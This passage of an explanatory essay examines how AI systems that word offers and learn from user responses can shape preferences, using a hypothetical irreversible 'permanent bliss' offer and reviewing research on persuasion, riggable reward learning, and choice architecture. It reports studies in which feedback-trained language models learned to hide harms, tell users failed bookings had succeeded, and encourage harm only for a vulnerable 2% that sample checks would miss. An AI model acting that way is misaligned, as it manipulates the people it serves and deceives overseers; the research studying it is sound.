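The chatbot reduced three of the biases but made the decoy more influential. Without AI, the decoy drew some people away from the cheap subscription but didn't lead more people to choose the expensive one, which it resembled. This fits the doubts about decoys in earlier research. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot correctly identified the decoy and warned that the decoy pushed people towards the expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice, which may explain why its advice made the bias worse.

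The other versions were less effective. Optional help significantly reduced anchoring but not the effects of sunk costs or outcome bias. The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. When BIT took the chatbots away and gave everyone new problems about sunk costs and decoys, the groups no longer differed, so people had not learned to resist these biases on their own.

Even the successes are uncertain because more people dropped out of the chatbot groups. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had the reflective one. If the people who gave up were the most prone to bias, the chatbots would look more helpful than they were. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

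The chatbot probably gave people roughly the right number, which may also explain why anchoring had less effect on them. About 9,900 babies are born in the United States each day, and BIT's regression implies that the median answer among people who had to consult the chatbot was about 8,800 after the low anchor and 9,700 after the high one. The chatbot could similarly correct a false belief about the side effects of bliss, but it could not look up how much compensation a person should want for never grieving again.

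A second assistant might therefore help someone check the facts in an offer, and could restate each figure in the opposite frame. But the decoy result suggests that it might also repeat the influence of the options the first system showed. An independent adviser would have to look for missing options as well as compare the ones shown.

### Choices that people can't repeat

Participants in these experiments picked e-books, signed petitions or imagined buying a fitness tracker, so none of them made an important choice that they couldn't undo. The researchers who ran the petition experiments note that their results may not extend to more consequential behaviour, such as getting vaccinated.

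A woman considering permanent bliss would probably be more careful than someone choosing a novel, but like everyone else, she would know much less about what she was choosing. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. We can't tell from these experiments whether her ignorance would make her easier to sway by more than her caution would make her harder to sway.

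The same researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

This fading makes persuasion less worrying for most political opinions but more worrying for a permanent choice. If agreement to the bliss procedure faded at the same rate, about 85 of every 100 people whom a system had talked into it would change their minds within ten months, but those who had the procedure on the day they agreed would have no chance to. A long delay would help only if somebody asked people again at the end and the system didn't keep persuading them in the meantime.

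Researchers could test how an AI system's choice of wording affects whether people accept an unfamiliar offer. They would give the system a fixed list of facts and several equivalent descriptions of each. For one group, the system would choose the descriptions it predicted would lead the most people to accept. For another, researchers would choose from the same descriptions at random. Any difference in acceptance would come from the system's choice of wording. Testing this with a permanent option would be unethical, but researchers could offer something unfamiliar that lasted several months and ask people afterwards whether they would agree to it again.

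## A preference learner that also writes the offer

The assistants in those experiments steered people because researchers had told them to. A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices or feedback and acts on it. Such a system could come to favour one wording of an offer without being told to, if it chooses the wording and its score depends on people's answers.

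Description invariance requires that a person give the same answer about an option when only its wording changes, but in many of the experiments the answers differed. A system that learns from people's answers while also choosing the wording can influence the answers it learns from, and it has an incentive to do so, like a pollster who is paid for certain answers.

### Scoring a thousand answers

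Suppose the system offers permanent bliss to 1,000 people and honours whatever they decide. If it uses wording A, 90 of them accept, and if it uses wording B, 490 do. These shares come from the students who were asked about being paid for a poetry reading or paying for it, and nobody knows what they would be for bliss. The designers could score the system in several ways:

| What the score counts | Wording A | Wording B | Favours |
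|---|---|---|---|
| People who accept | 90 | 490 | B |
| People whose choice the system honours | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| People who later approve of their choice | 90 × 100% + 910 × 80% = 818 | 490 × 100% + 510 × 80% = 898 | B |
| Answers the system predicts correctly | 910 | 510 | A |

The approval rates are invented. Everyone who accepts bliss later approves, as do 80% of those who refuse. In the last row, the system has only the overall shares, so its most accurate prediction is always that a person will refuse.

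Counting honoured choices, which sounds the most respectful of these scores, gives the system full marks whether a person accepts or refuses. If nobody moves in the opposite direction, 400 people would refuse under wording A and accept under wording B, and the system would score the same either way. Anything else the designers reward, even a tiny bonus for short conversations, could then determine which wording the system uses and therefore what all 400 choose.

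With later approval, the score is 800 + 0.2*n, where *n* is the number of people who accept, so the highest-scoring wording is one that everyone accepts.

### Approval that comes with the bliss

Asking people whether they approve afterwards, when they know what they chose, improves on counting acceptances only if they could have disapproved. Suppose the system assigns a 30% probability to bliss being good for a particular woman by her current standards. She accepts, and a year later she approves. If blissful people always approve, she would have approved whether or not the choice was good by those standards, so the probability should still be 30%.

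Approval after a change is sometimes informative. A man who recovers from depression may be glad that his family talked him into treatment, and his gladness is some evidence that they were right, since plenty of people regret treatments. If the woman's happiness matters whatever she wanted before, as a hedonist could argue, the designers could score happiness directly. Her approval would still be weak evidence of what she had wanted.

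The regrets of people who refused are more informative. Under wording A, 182 people refuse and later disapprove of their choice. Refusing does not guarantee later disapproval, so some of them may really have wanted bliss.

### Making people easier to predict

Rewarding a system for correct predictions may be harmful even though its score doesn't depend on what people choose. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a news site's recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its readers, or by changing the readers until their clicks are easier to predict. Similarly, a wording that got 99% of 1,000 people to accept bliss, or 99% to refuse it, would give the system 990 correct predictions.

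A system may not act on such an incentive if its training rewards only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case, and they tested what would reveal it. In one experiment, learners played a game in which defecting earned them half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lost them a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded them only for the current round, so they should have defected, and ordinary learners did.

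The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. These learners often cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the researchers compared scores, so selection favoured them.

In a simulated news service, this kind of selection made predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, so it can't measure how strong the effect is in real readers. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

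Designers could reproduce this problem with the bliss offer if they trained each version of the system only on the next answer but kept whichever version had the best results at the end of the month.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easier and earns 10 points, while succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If both parents would give the same advice, asking either one reveals it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high score will ask the mother.

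Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's own actions can change what it should expect to conclude. Learning about bliss is riggable for the 400 people whose answer depends on the wording, because choosing B is like choosing the mother. It isn't riggable for the other 600, who give the same answer either way.

Holding the overall result constant wouldn't be enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal so that the other side has to win instead. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one that has to win, but the program can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier. A rule that held acceptances of bliss at 290 in every 1,000 could fail in a similar way, because the system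 could still give wording B to the people whose acceptance would earn it the most.

### Whose preferences to satisfy

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) include preference changes in the decision problem. Their model lets a person's reward function change over time and lets the AI's actions change it, whereas the usual model scores every outcome with one fixed reward function.

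The main example is a man called Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first conspiracy video at −100. Once he has been converted, he scores each further video at 100. By the third video, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up the scores he gives at the time will convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such videos and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no course of action is best by both standards.

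Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such cases. Here is how each might apply to bliss:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness | Applied to the bliss offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | Decades of satisfaction outweigh a brief objection |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection | The system seeks as many acceptances as possible |
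| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Locks them in, even if she comes to hate the result | She may have had no preference before the offer |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve them | She might never have thought about bliss |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow only inaction | The system can't provide bliss, or perhaps even ask about it |
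| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Misses later costs, as clickbait does | The system picks whatever wording pleases her immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it | The designers decide whether she wants bliss |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction | The system withholds bliss if any version of her would object |

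They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

Protecting people like Bob by respecting their initial preferences can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

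One of their theorems closely fits the case of permanent bliss. It covers a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible step from one to the other. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will take the step if her average satisfaction afterwards would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it. Suppose a woman rates her ordinary days at 6 and would rate blissful ones at 10, while the day the system talks her into bliss counts as −1,000. After 253 days, the total reward is higher than it would have been without the step.

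We can't tell from the mathematics which set of preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues show that the opposite answer can seem right for the same formal problem when they change the story so that the influence looks like help. People who disagree about bliss could accept every number in the example and still disagree about what the system should do.

### Governing the influence itself

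In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from research on constructed preferences that an AI system can't avoid influencing what people want, so they focus on governing that influence. In their model, a person's beliefs and preferences change in response to two separate inputs, the AI's actions and the "interaction structure", which includes how options are framed. The system learns which actions to take, while designers and institutions set the interaction structure.

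This would take the choice between A and B away from the system. Keeping the inputs apart is hard in a chatbot, though, because most of its actions consist of wording something. Kanwal and Tran themselves expect that future systems will need to plan their actions and the interaction structure together.

The system may then try to improve people's wellbeing only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against each other for long.
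- Reflective endorsement: the person should still approve at the end.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Permanent bliss might satisfy the first two constraints because a blissful person feels no conflict or regret. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences she has at the end, so the endorsement constraint has the same weakness as counting later approval. Epistemic integrity doesn't help choose between two accurate wordings.

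Bounded influence depends on which wording is the baseline. Wording B changes 400 answers relative to wording A, but A also changes 400 relative to B. The formula also measures the change in people's average preferences, so a wording that made 200 people keener on bliss and 200 others equally less keen might count as having no influence.

Empowerment gives the clearest reason for caution, since a permanent change removes options while the system is still unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these quantities and how much influence to allow.

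### What models learn from approval

Experiments on language models suggest that training on approval can produce the behaviour these formal models predict. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the setting most like the bliss offer, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and were more likely to rate the model's later replies highly. The model learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead.

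Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because every user who tried the harmful thing had a good experience. It would be realistic if users were in permanent bliss. They also found that when only 2% of users in a therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave well with everyone else. A safety check on a sample of ordinary users could easily have missed this.

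Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in another. A model that booked tickets had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped doing this but started talking users out of booking.

Later work found similar trade-offs in other simulated settings. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win over customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Harmful behaviour emerged even when the researchers told models to stay truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can magnify a bias in people's ratings. If replies that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than other replies, training pushes the model towards agreeing. By the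 same logic, a small difference in reward between two wordings could lead a system to use the better-scoring one nearly every time.

People's ratings don't always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

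*RLHS* (2025) offers the best case for relying on later approval. It trained AI advisers on feedback that evaluators gave after seeing simulated consequences of the advice. This served users better than training on immediate reactions, and satisfaction stayed high. The method also has the advantage that a person can judge a simulated future of bliss without first becoming blissful. But the system would have to describe that future to her, and she might judge it differently if it were called "freedom from suffering" rather than "the end of striving".

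None of these experiments gave a model a choice between equivalent wordings. They show that models can learn to influence the people who score them, but not how much influence they could have through wording alone.

### Treating the wording as a source of error

An optimist might reply that these systems take people's responses too literally. A good learner would correct for people's systematic mistakes, just as a doctor allows for a patient who always plays down his pain.

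Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner of this kind. It scores many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases by how well each explains what a person did. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a long detour that avoids a doughnut shop. The learner put the probability that this person prefers the café at 59%, whereas a simpler learner would conclude that they prefer doughnuts. The detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same behaviour, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to show a clear majority.

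The learner could allow for temptation because the researchers had given it a model of temptation. They mention framing effects as another systematic bias but don't model them.

A learner that tried to do so for the bliss offer would run into a problem. Suppose it assumes that each wording multiplies the odds of acceptance by some amount. The odds are 90 to 910 under A and 490 to 510 under B, so they are about 9.7 times as high under B. This ratio fits many different assumptions:

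| Assumption about the wordings | Share who would accept without any influence |
|---|---|
| A is neutral and B encourages acceptance | 9% |
| A discourages acceptance as much as B encourages it | 24% |
| B is neutral and A discourages acceptance | 49% |
| Both discourage acceptance | More than 49% |

Every row predicts the same 90 and 490 acceptances. Testing more wordings wouldn't show which row is correct. Ten wordings would give the learner ten acceptance rates, but it would have to estimate eleven unknowns, the influence of each wording and the underlying preference.

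### Five explanations for the same two answers

This difficulty goes well beyond wording. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour using a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and accounts for all her mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted.

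Take a woman who would refuse bliss under wording A and accept it under B, and suppose the system already knows this. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Correctly under B, wrongly under A |
| To stay as she is | Correctly under A, wrongly under B |
| To refuse when she hears A and accept when she hears B | Always correctly |
| To accept when she hears A and refuse when she hears B | Always wrongly |
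| Nothing in particular | She follows the wording |

Watching her for longer won't help, because the system can already predict everything she does.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that doing so here makes the problem worse. The last three explanations need little more than a record of her behaviour and a short rule. A realistic account has to specify which mistakes she makes and how large they are, which takes much more information. Reversing both her preferences and her way of choosing also gives an account about as simple as the original. Their claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove.

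A system that remained uncertain wouldn't necessarily be cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner may act on an unlikely preference if it is easy enough to satisfy. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the woman wants to stay as she is. It values her present life at 6 points whether or not she wants bliss, and it values bliss at 4 points if she doesn't want it and 30 if she does. The expected value of bliss is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6, which is more than 6, so the system will try to get her to accept.

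### What the learner would have to assume

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. A preference learner would also need normative assumptions, and several could apply to the bliss offer.

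The designers could get a single figure by declaring one wording neutral, but their choice would decide whether 9% of people count as wanting bliss, as under wording A, or 49%, as under wording B.

Designers of a preference learner could rely on human judges, as Evans and colleagues did. Most people have given in to temptation and regretted it, so they can recognise when temptation explains someone else's detour. But no judge has experienced permanent bliss, so each would have to rely on a written description, and its wording could affect their judgment.

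A third possibility is to measure how much a wording influences choices that people know well, and apply the same correction to bliss. If B doubled the odds of acceptance for familiar options compared with A, the corrected odds for bliss would still be almost five times as high under B as under A. The learner would also have to assume that wording affects both kinds of choice equally, but the beef-tasting evidence suggests that wording matters less once people have experience.

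The system could also study how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Staying in fits both motives, but if we could see that she was calculating her odds from the cards alone, money would be the better explanation. If the system studied a woman considering bliss in this way, it might find that wording A reminded her of her daughter and wording B of her back pain, but somebody would still have to decide which thought was the distraction.

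A more modest assumption is that people want what they would choose under every equivalent wording. If A and B were the only wordings, and nobody moved in the opposite direction, 90 people would want bliss and 510 wouldn't, but the assumption would leave the other 400 undecided. The system also couldn't easily tell who belonged to which group, because the wording a person hears first may influence how they answer the second.

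For a familiar option, designers could check any of these assumptions against what people choose after trying it. They can't do this for permanent bliss, because people who have tried it approve of it whether or not the assumption was right.

The 400 may have no hidden preference. Armstrong and Mindermann treat "she wants nothing in particular" as an absurd account of human behaviour. That is right for a whole life, but the account may be roughly true when a person faces one question about something she has never experienced. The system would then be wrong to assume that her acceptance under B revealed a preference she already had, because its choice of wording helped to produce that preference.

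## Deciding which answers count and who may choose the wording

In the example of 1,000 people, 400 would refuse permanent bliss under wording A and accept it under wording B. They may have no underlying preference, but the system still has to do something with their answers. Economists have worked on this problem because governments face it too, for instance when people's pension choices depend on how an employer sets up the form.

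### Counting only the choices that people never reverse

Economists usually respect choices because they think choices reveal what people want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) respect choices in their own right, so they don't need to find a hidden preference. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, however the options are presented.

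To state this formally, let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options a person is willing to choose from a menu *X* under conditions *d*. The conditions include the wording, the default, any anchor and the time of asking. Option *x* is better than option *y* if *y* is never in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any menu that contains both, whatever *d* is. If A and B are the only wordings, and nobody moves in the opposite direction, the rule sorts the 1,000 people like this:

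| Under wording A | Under wording B | People | Better for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 90 | Bliss |
| Refuse | Refuse | 510 | Their present life |
| Refuse | Accept | 400 | Neither |

"Neither" doesn't mean the two are equally good. Someone who found them exactly equal would accept bliss if the system added $100 to the offer, but many of the 400 would probably still refuse it under wording A.

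The rule leaves many cases undecided, but its rankings can't form a circle. Suppose it ranked bliss above a weekend trial, the trial above a woman's present life, and her present life above bliss. If she had all three to choose from, she would have to pick one. But she never picks an option when one ranked above it is available, and here every option has one ranked above it. The three rankings therefore can't all hold, so nobody could use the rule's rankings as a money pump. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that settled more cases would sometimes overrule a person's choice.

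The rule leaves more cases undecided when the presentation affects people more strongly. Suppose a shopper would pay at most $9 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low anchor and at most $28 after seeing a high one. Under the rule, buying the wine is better for her at $5 and worse at $40, but between $9 and $28 the rule doesn't rank buying and not buying. If anchors moved her maximum price by only a dollar or two, as the weaker replications suggest they might, the rule would settle nearly every case.

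Applying the rule requires distinguishing the option from its presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour belongs to the option because the car is the same colour whoever picks it. A number the buyer happened to see while deciding doesn't affect the car she gets, so it belongs to the presentation. By this test, whether a woman's family has already moved into experience machines is part of the option, while the name the system gives to bliss is part of the presentation.

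### Discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel would ignore choices made by people who misperceive their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. This choice does not show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. Evidence that a choice is defective has to come from outside the choice, such as from a test of what the person understood.

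This proposal works well for the lung cancer problem. If we count only the people in Milan who saw new deaths listed separately, and so were less likely to misread the figures, almost no conflict remains between the survival and mortality versions.

The system could likewise give people a short quiz after each description of bliss. If many readers of wording A thought bliss meant sedation, their refusals wouldn't count. But if people understood the facts equally well under both wordings, there would be no reason to discard either set of answers.

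Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the 400 which of their two answers they trust just gives them one more choice, which someone also has to word. If the wording affected that choice, we would need a further question about it, and so on without end.

### How many people have a stable answer

Outside a thought experiment, the system can't tell which of the three groups a person belongs to, because she hears only one wording. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to calculate the size of each group anyway. Their method can be applied to the Whitman reading, which 9% of students would attend for free after considering being paid, and 49% after considering paying:

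1. The question about being paid puts people off, so the 9% who would attend despite it would attend after either question.
2. The question about paying makes people keener, so the 51% who refuse despite it would refuse after either question.
3. The remaining 40% follow the question.
4. Of the 60% with a stable answer, 9 / (9 + 51) = 15% want to attend.

The calculation depends on four assumptions, which are less secure for bliss than for poetry:

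| Assumption | Poetry reading | Permanent bliss |
|---|---|---|
| The presentation doesn't change which outcome a person prefers | Plausible, unless the question affects how much she enjoys the reading | Plausible only if the wordings state the same facts |
| The groups are alike except for the presentation they get | A random digit decided who got which question | The system must assign wordings at random, not pick one for each person |
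| People who give the same answer either way want what they choose | Some may have the wrong idea of Whitman | Everyone could make the same mistake under both wordings |
| The presentation pushes people in only one direction | A few may resent being asked to pay | Some may distrust a cheerful description and accept a blunt one |

If the last assumption is false, 15% is too high. Suppose 5% of students would attend only after the question about being paid. Then 4% would attend either way and 46% would refuse either way, so 4 / 50 = 8% of those with a stable answer want to go.

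The other students' preferences are much harder to determine. If the question shifts answers in only one direction, between 9% and 49% of all students would really prefer to attend. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 58%, so most students could prefer to attend even though most refuse under both presentations.

The 15% figure would apply to everyone only if people who are easily swayed wanted the same things as people who aren't. But in data on a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to join. With bliss, the difference might be reversed, because people in constant pain may accept it however the system describes it. People whose answers don't depend on the wording would then be more likely to want bliss than the rest.

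The sample was also small. The 9% represents four of 46 students. If two more had wanted to attend, the estimate of 15% would have been about 20%, and if two fewer had, it would have been about 8%.

Goldin and Reck suggest ways to learn about the people whose choices follow the presentation. For example, researchers could have some people memorise a ten-digit number, which should make them easier to sway without changing what they want. Comparing them with undistracted people would show what this group chooses when it can concentrate. The comparison helps if distraction hides a preference. If the 400 have no preference about bliss, the calculation covers only the 60% who do, and somebody has to decide on other grounds what to offer the rest.

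### Serving people as they judge themselves

Thaler and Sunstein think that whoever arranges a choice can't avoid making such decisions. Their best-known example is the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food she displays prominently. She can't just give them what they would choose on their own, because she has to put something at the front and their choices depend on what it is. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

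An AI system that offers people permanent bliss has to word the offer somehow, just as a cafeteria director has to arrange the food somehow. But the offer itself is optional, whereas a cafeteria has to display food.

It is also unclear which of the customers' judgements the director should follow. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use this model use psychology to explain the mistakes, but simply assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences.

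Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery was due at the same time of day. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but perfect attention and unlimited intelligence wouldn't determine whether a Mars bar is better than an apple. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing, since those options can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's psychology.

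The choice between bliss and an ordinary life is more like the choice of snack. A woman with unlimited intelligence could foresee every consequence of accepting bliss, but she would still have to decide how much she cares about being able to grieve.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends Thaler and Sunstein's approach without assuming an inner agent. It bases corrected preferences on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well she reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology, but a woman torn between relief and striving could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either one.

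Sugden goes further in his book *The Community of Advantage* and rejects the aim of satisfying corrected preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes him as trying to replace utilitarianism, the usual moral basis of economics, with contractarianism. A contractarian economist looks for arrangements that each person could agree to for her own benefit, rather than advising a benevolent planner on how to maximise welfare. Sugden thinks people benefit from opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable. The 400 are then free to accept or refuse, and nobody has to work out what they really want.

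This view works better for shopping than for an offer of permanent bliss. A shopper who buys a Mars bar today can buy an apple tomorrow, so her unstable preferences do her little harm. Offering bliss adds an opportunity, but a woman who accepts it can never again choose a life in which she grieves. Bliss that she had to renew each month would preserve more of her opportunities. The view also gives little guidance on how to word the offer, because she has the same options under A and B.

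### Sunstein on AI as a choice architect

A choice architect is whoever decides how options are described, ordered and preset. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) is optimistic that AI can do this job well. He describes "choice engines" that ask people about their circumstances and preferences, then recommend options. The main advantage of these engines is that they can treat people differently. For example, graphic warnings on sugary drinks can influence people without self-control problems more than people with them, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. A choice engine could show them only to the people they would help.

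A choice engine could correct for present bias, the tendency to undervalue the future. For example, a buyer might reject a car that costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. Sunstein assumes that a rational person adds up her wellbeing over her whole life, with a reasonable discount for the future. If a choice engine measured wellbeing by how people feel, it would recommend permanent bliss to almost everyone and treat hesitation as present bias. Sunstein needn't accept that measure, and he insists on a high degree of free choice because people care about different things. But an engine can't distinguish someone who is neglecting her future from someone who values something other than pleasant feelings unless its designers have decided what counts as wellbeing.

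Sunstein also warns that AI may have biases of its own, and that its designers may care more about people's money than their welfare. To show how easily AI could manipulate people, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to getting consumers to buy an expensive car. Its suggestions included showing them a far more expensive car first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price, adding a less attractive option at a slightly higher price, and letting people take the car home so that it would feel like theirs.

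He therefore wants regulators to examine every form of choice architecture for deception and manipulation. The law might also restrict options that are clearly worse than others on the menu, which would rule out decoys. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) similarly argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity if the law protects people from manipulation.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, argues that a choice engine would be most dangerous if it worked. The classical argument for freedom of choice is that people know their own interests best, and an engine that could identify those interests better than they can would undermine that argument. This danger seems less immediate for permanent bliss, because nobody has shown how a system could identify what people want when they have no settled preference.

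Mills (2022) argues in *The autonomous choice architect* that the humans who program such systems remain responsible for the systems' influence. If a system learned to prefer wording B because more people accepted when they saw it, its developers couldn't excuse themselves by saying that nobody had told it to.

### Testing rules for the offer

Using the poetry figures, and assuming again that wording pushes people in only one direction, we can compare what several rules would do to 1,000 people:

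| Rule | Receive bliss | Of these, would have refused under the other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads wording B | 490 | 400 |
| A coin toss decides which wording each person reads | 290 | 200 |
| Everyone reads wording A | 90 | 0 |
| Only people who would accept under both wordings receive it | 90 | 0 |
| The system makes no offer | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the wording by coin toss prevents anyone from picking it to get a particular answer, but it brings the overall result closer to an even split than the result among people whose answer doesn't depend on the wording. Here, 29% of all people accept, compared with 15% of that group.

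Telling people about the coin toss doesn't seem to be enough either. The Whitman students could see that an arbitrary digit had decided which of the two questions they answered, and their answers still differed widely. The experiment had no comparison group that was unaware of this, so knowing it may have reduced the effect, but it clearly didn't remove it.

Those students answered only one of the questions they saw. The system could instead show everyone both wordings before asking for a single answer. This is easy to do and gives people more reasons to consider, but the evidence from medical treatments suggests that the positive description may still have more influence. The order may matter too, so the system could randomize it and check whether acceptances changed. It could also ask for an answer after each wording and tell people if their answers differed. Telling them wouldn't give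 them a preference, but anyone about to make a permanent choice would have good reason to know that her answer depended on the wording.

Forcing people to choose, with no default, would probably bring in some who would otherwise never get round to asking, as with organ donation, but the wording would still influence their answers. Sunstein adds in *Choosing Not to Choose* that some people would rather leave a decision to somebody they trust, and that making them choose can itself be paternalistic.

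One way to carry out Kanwal and Tran's proposal that designers and institutions should control how options are framed is to have someone other than the system write the offer. The e-book experiment suggests that this would help a great deal, since readers chose sponsored books far less often when the chatbot gave neutral descriptions. An independent author has no reason to favour B just because more people accept the offer under it, but still has to choose between A and B and may not realise how much the choice matters. The author's text would also be of little use if the system could then discuss it with people in its own words.

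The strictest of these rules is to provide bliss only to people who would accept it under every wording. The system needn't ask anyone twice if wording pushes people in only one direction, so that anyone who accepts under A would also accept under B. It could test the wordings on random groups and then use the one under which the fewest people accept.

Somebody can nearly always write a less attractive description that is still true. For example, "You will feel cheerful at your daughter's funeral" might reduce acceptances from 90 to 20. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same problem, because adding presentations can make a settled case undecided but never the reverse. Someone therefore has to decide which wordings are reasonable, and that decision could matter as much as the choice between A and B.

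Asking people again after a delay has better evidence behind it, because both the preference shifts that accompany a decision and the effects of AI persuasion on opinions faded in the experiments. Several months without further persuasion should therefore remove much of the influence of a single conversation.

However, people who are asked repeatedly may stick to their first answer just to be consistent, as the wine buyers seem to have done. A rule that requires a yes every time will also exclude people with a fairly firm preference because of ordinary changes of mood. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten, independently each time, has only a 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% chance of saying yes all six times when asked with two wordings on each of three occasions.

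Making no offer avoids all these problems for the 400, but it also denies bliss to the 90 who would accept it under either wording. A less drastic policy would provide bliss only to people who ask for it unprompted. But they would first have to hear about it from someone, and that person would have to choose how to describe it.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act already forbids some of the ways in which a system might word an offer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions of the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must be met:

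- A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
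- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

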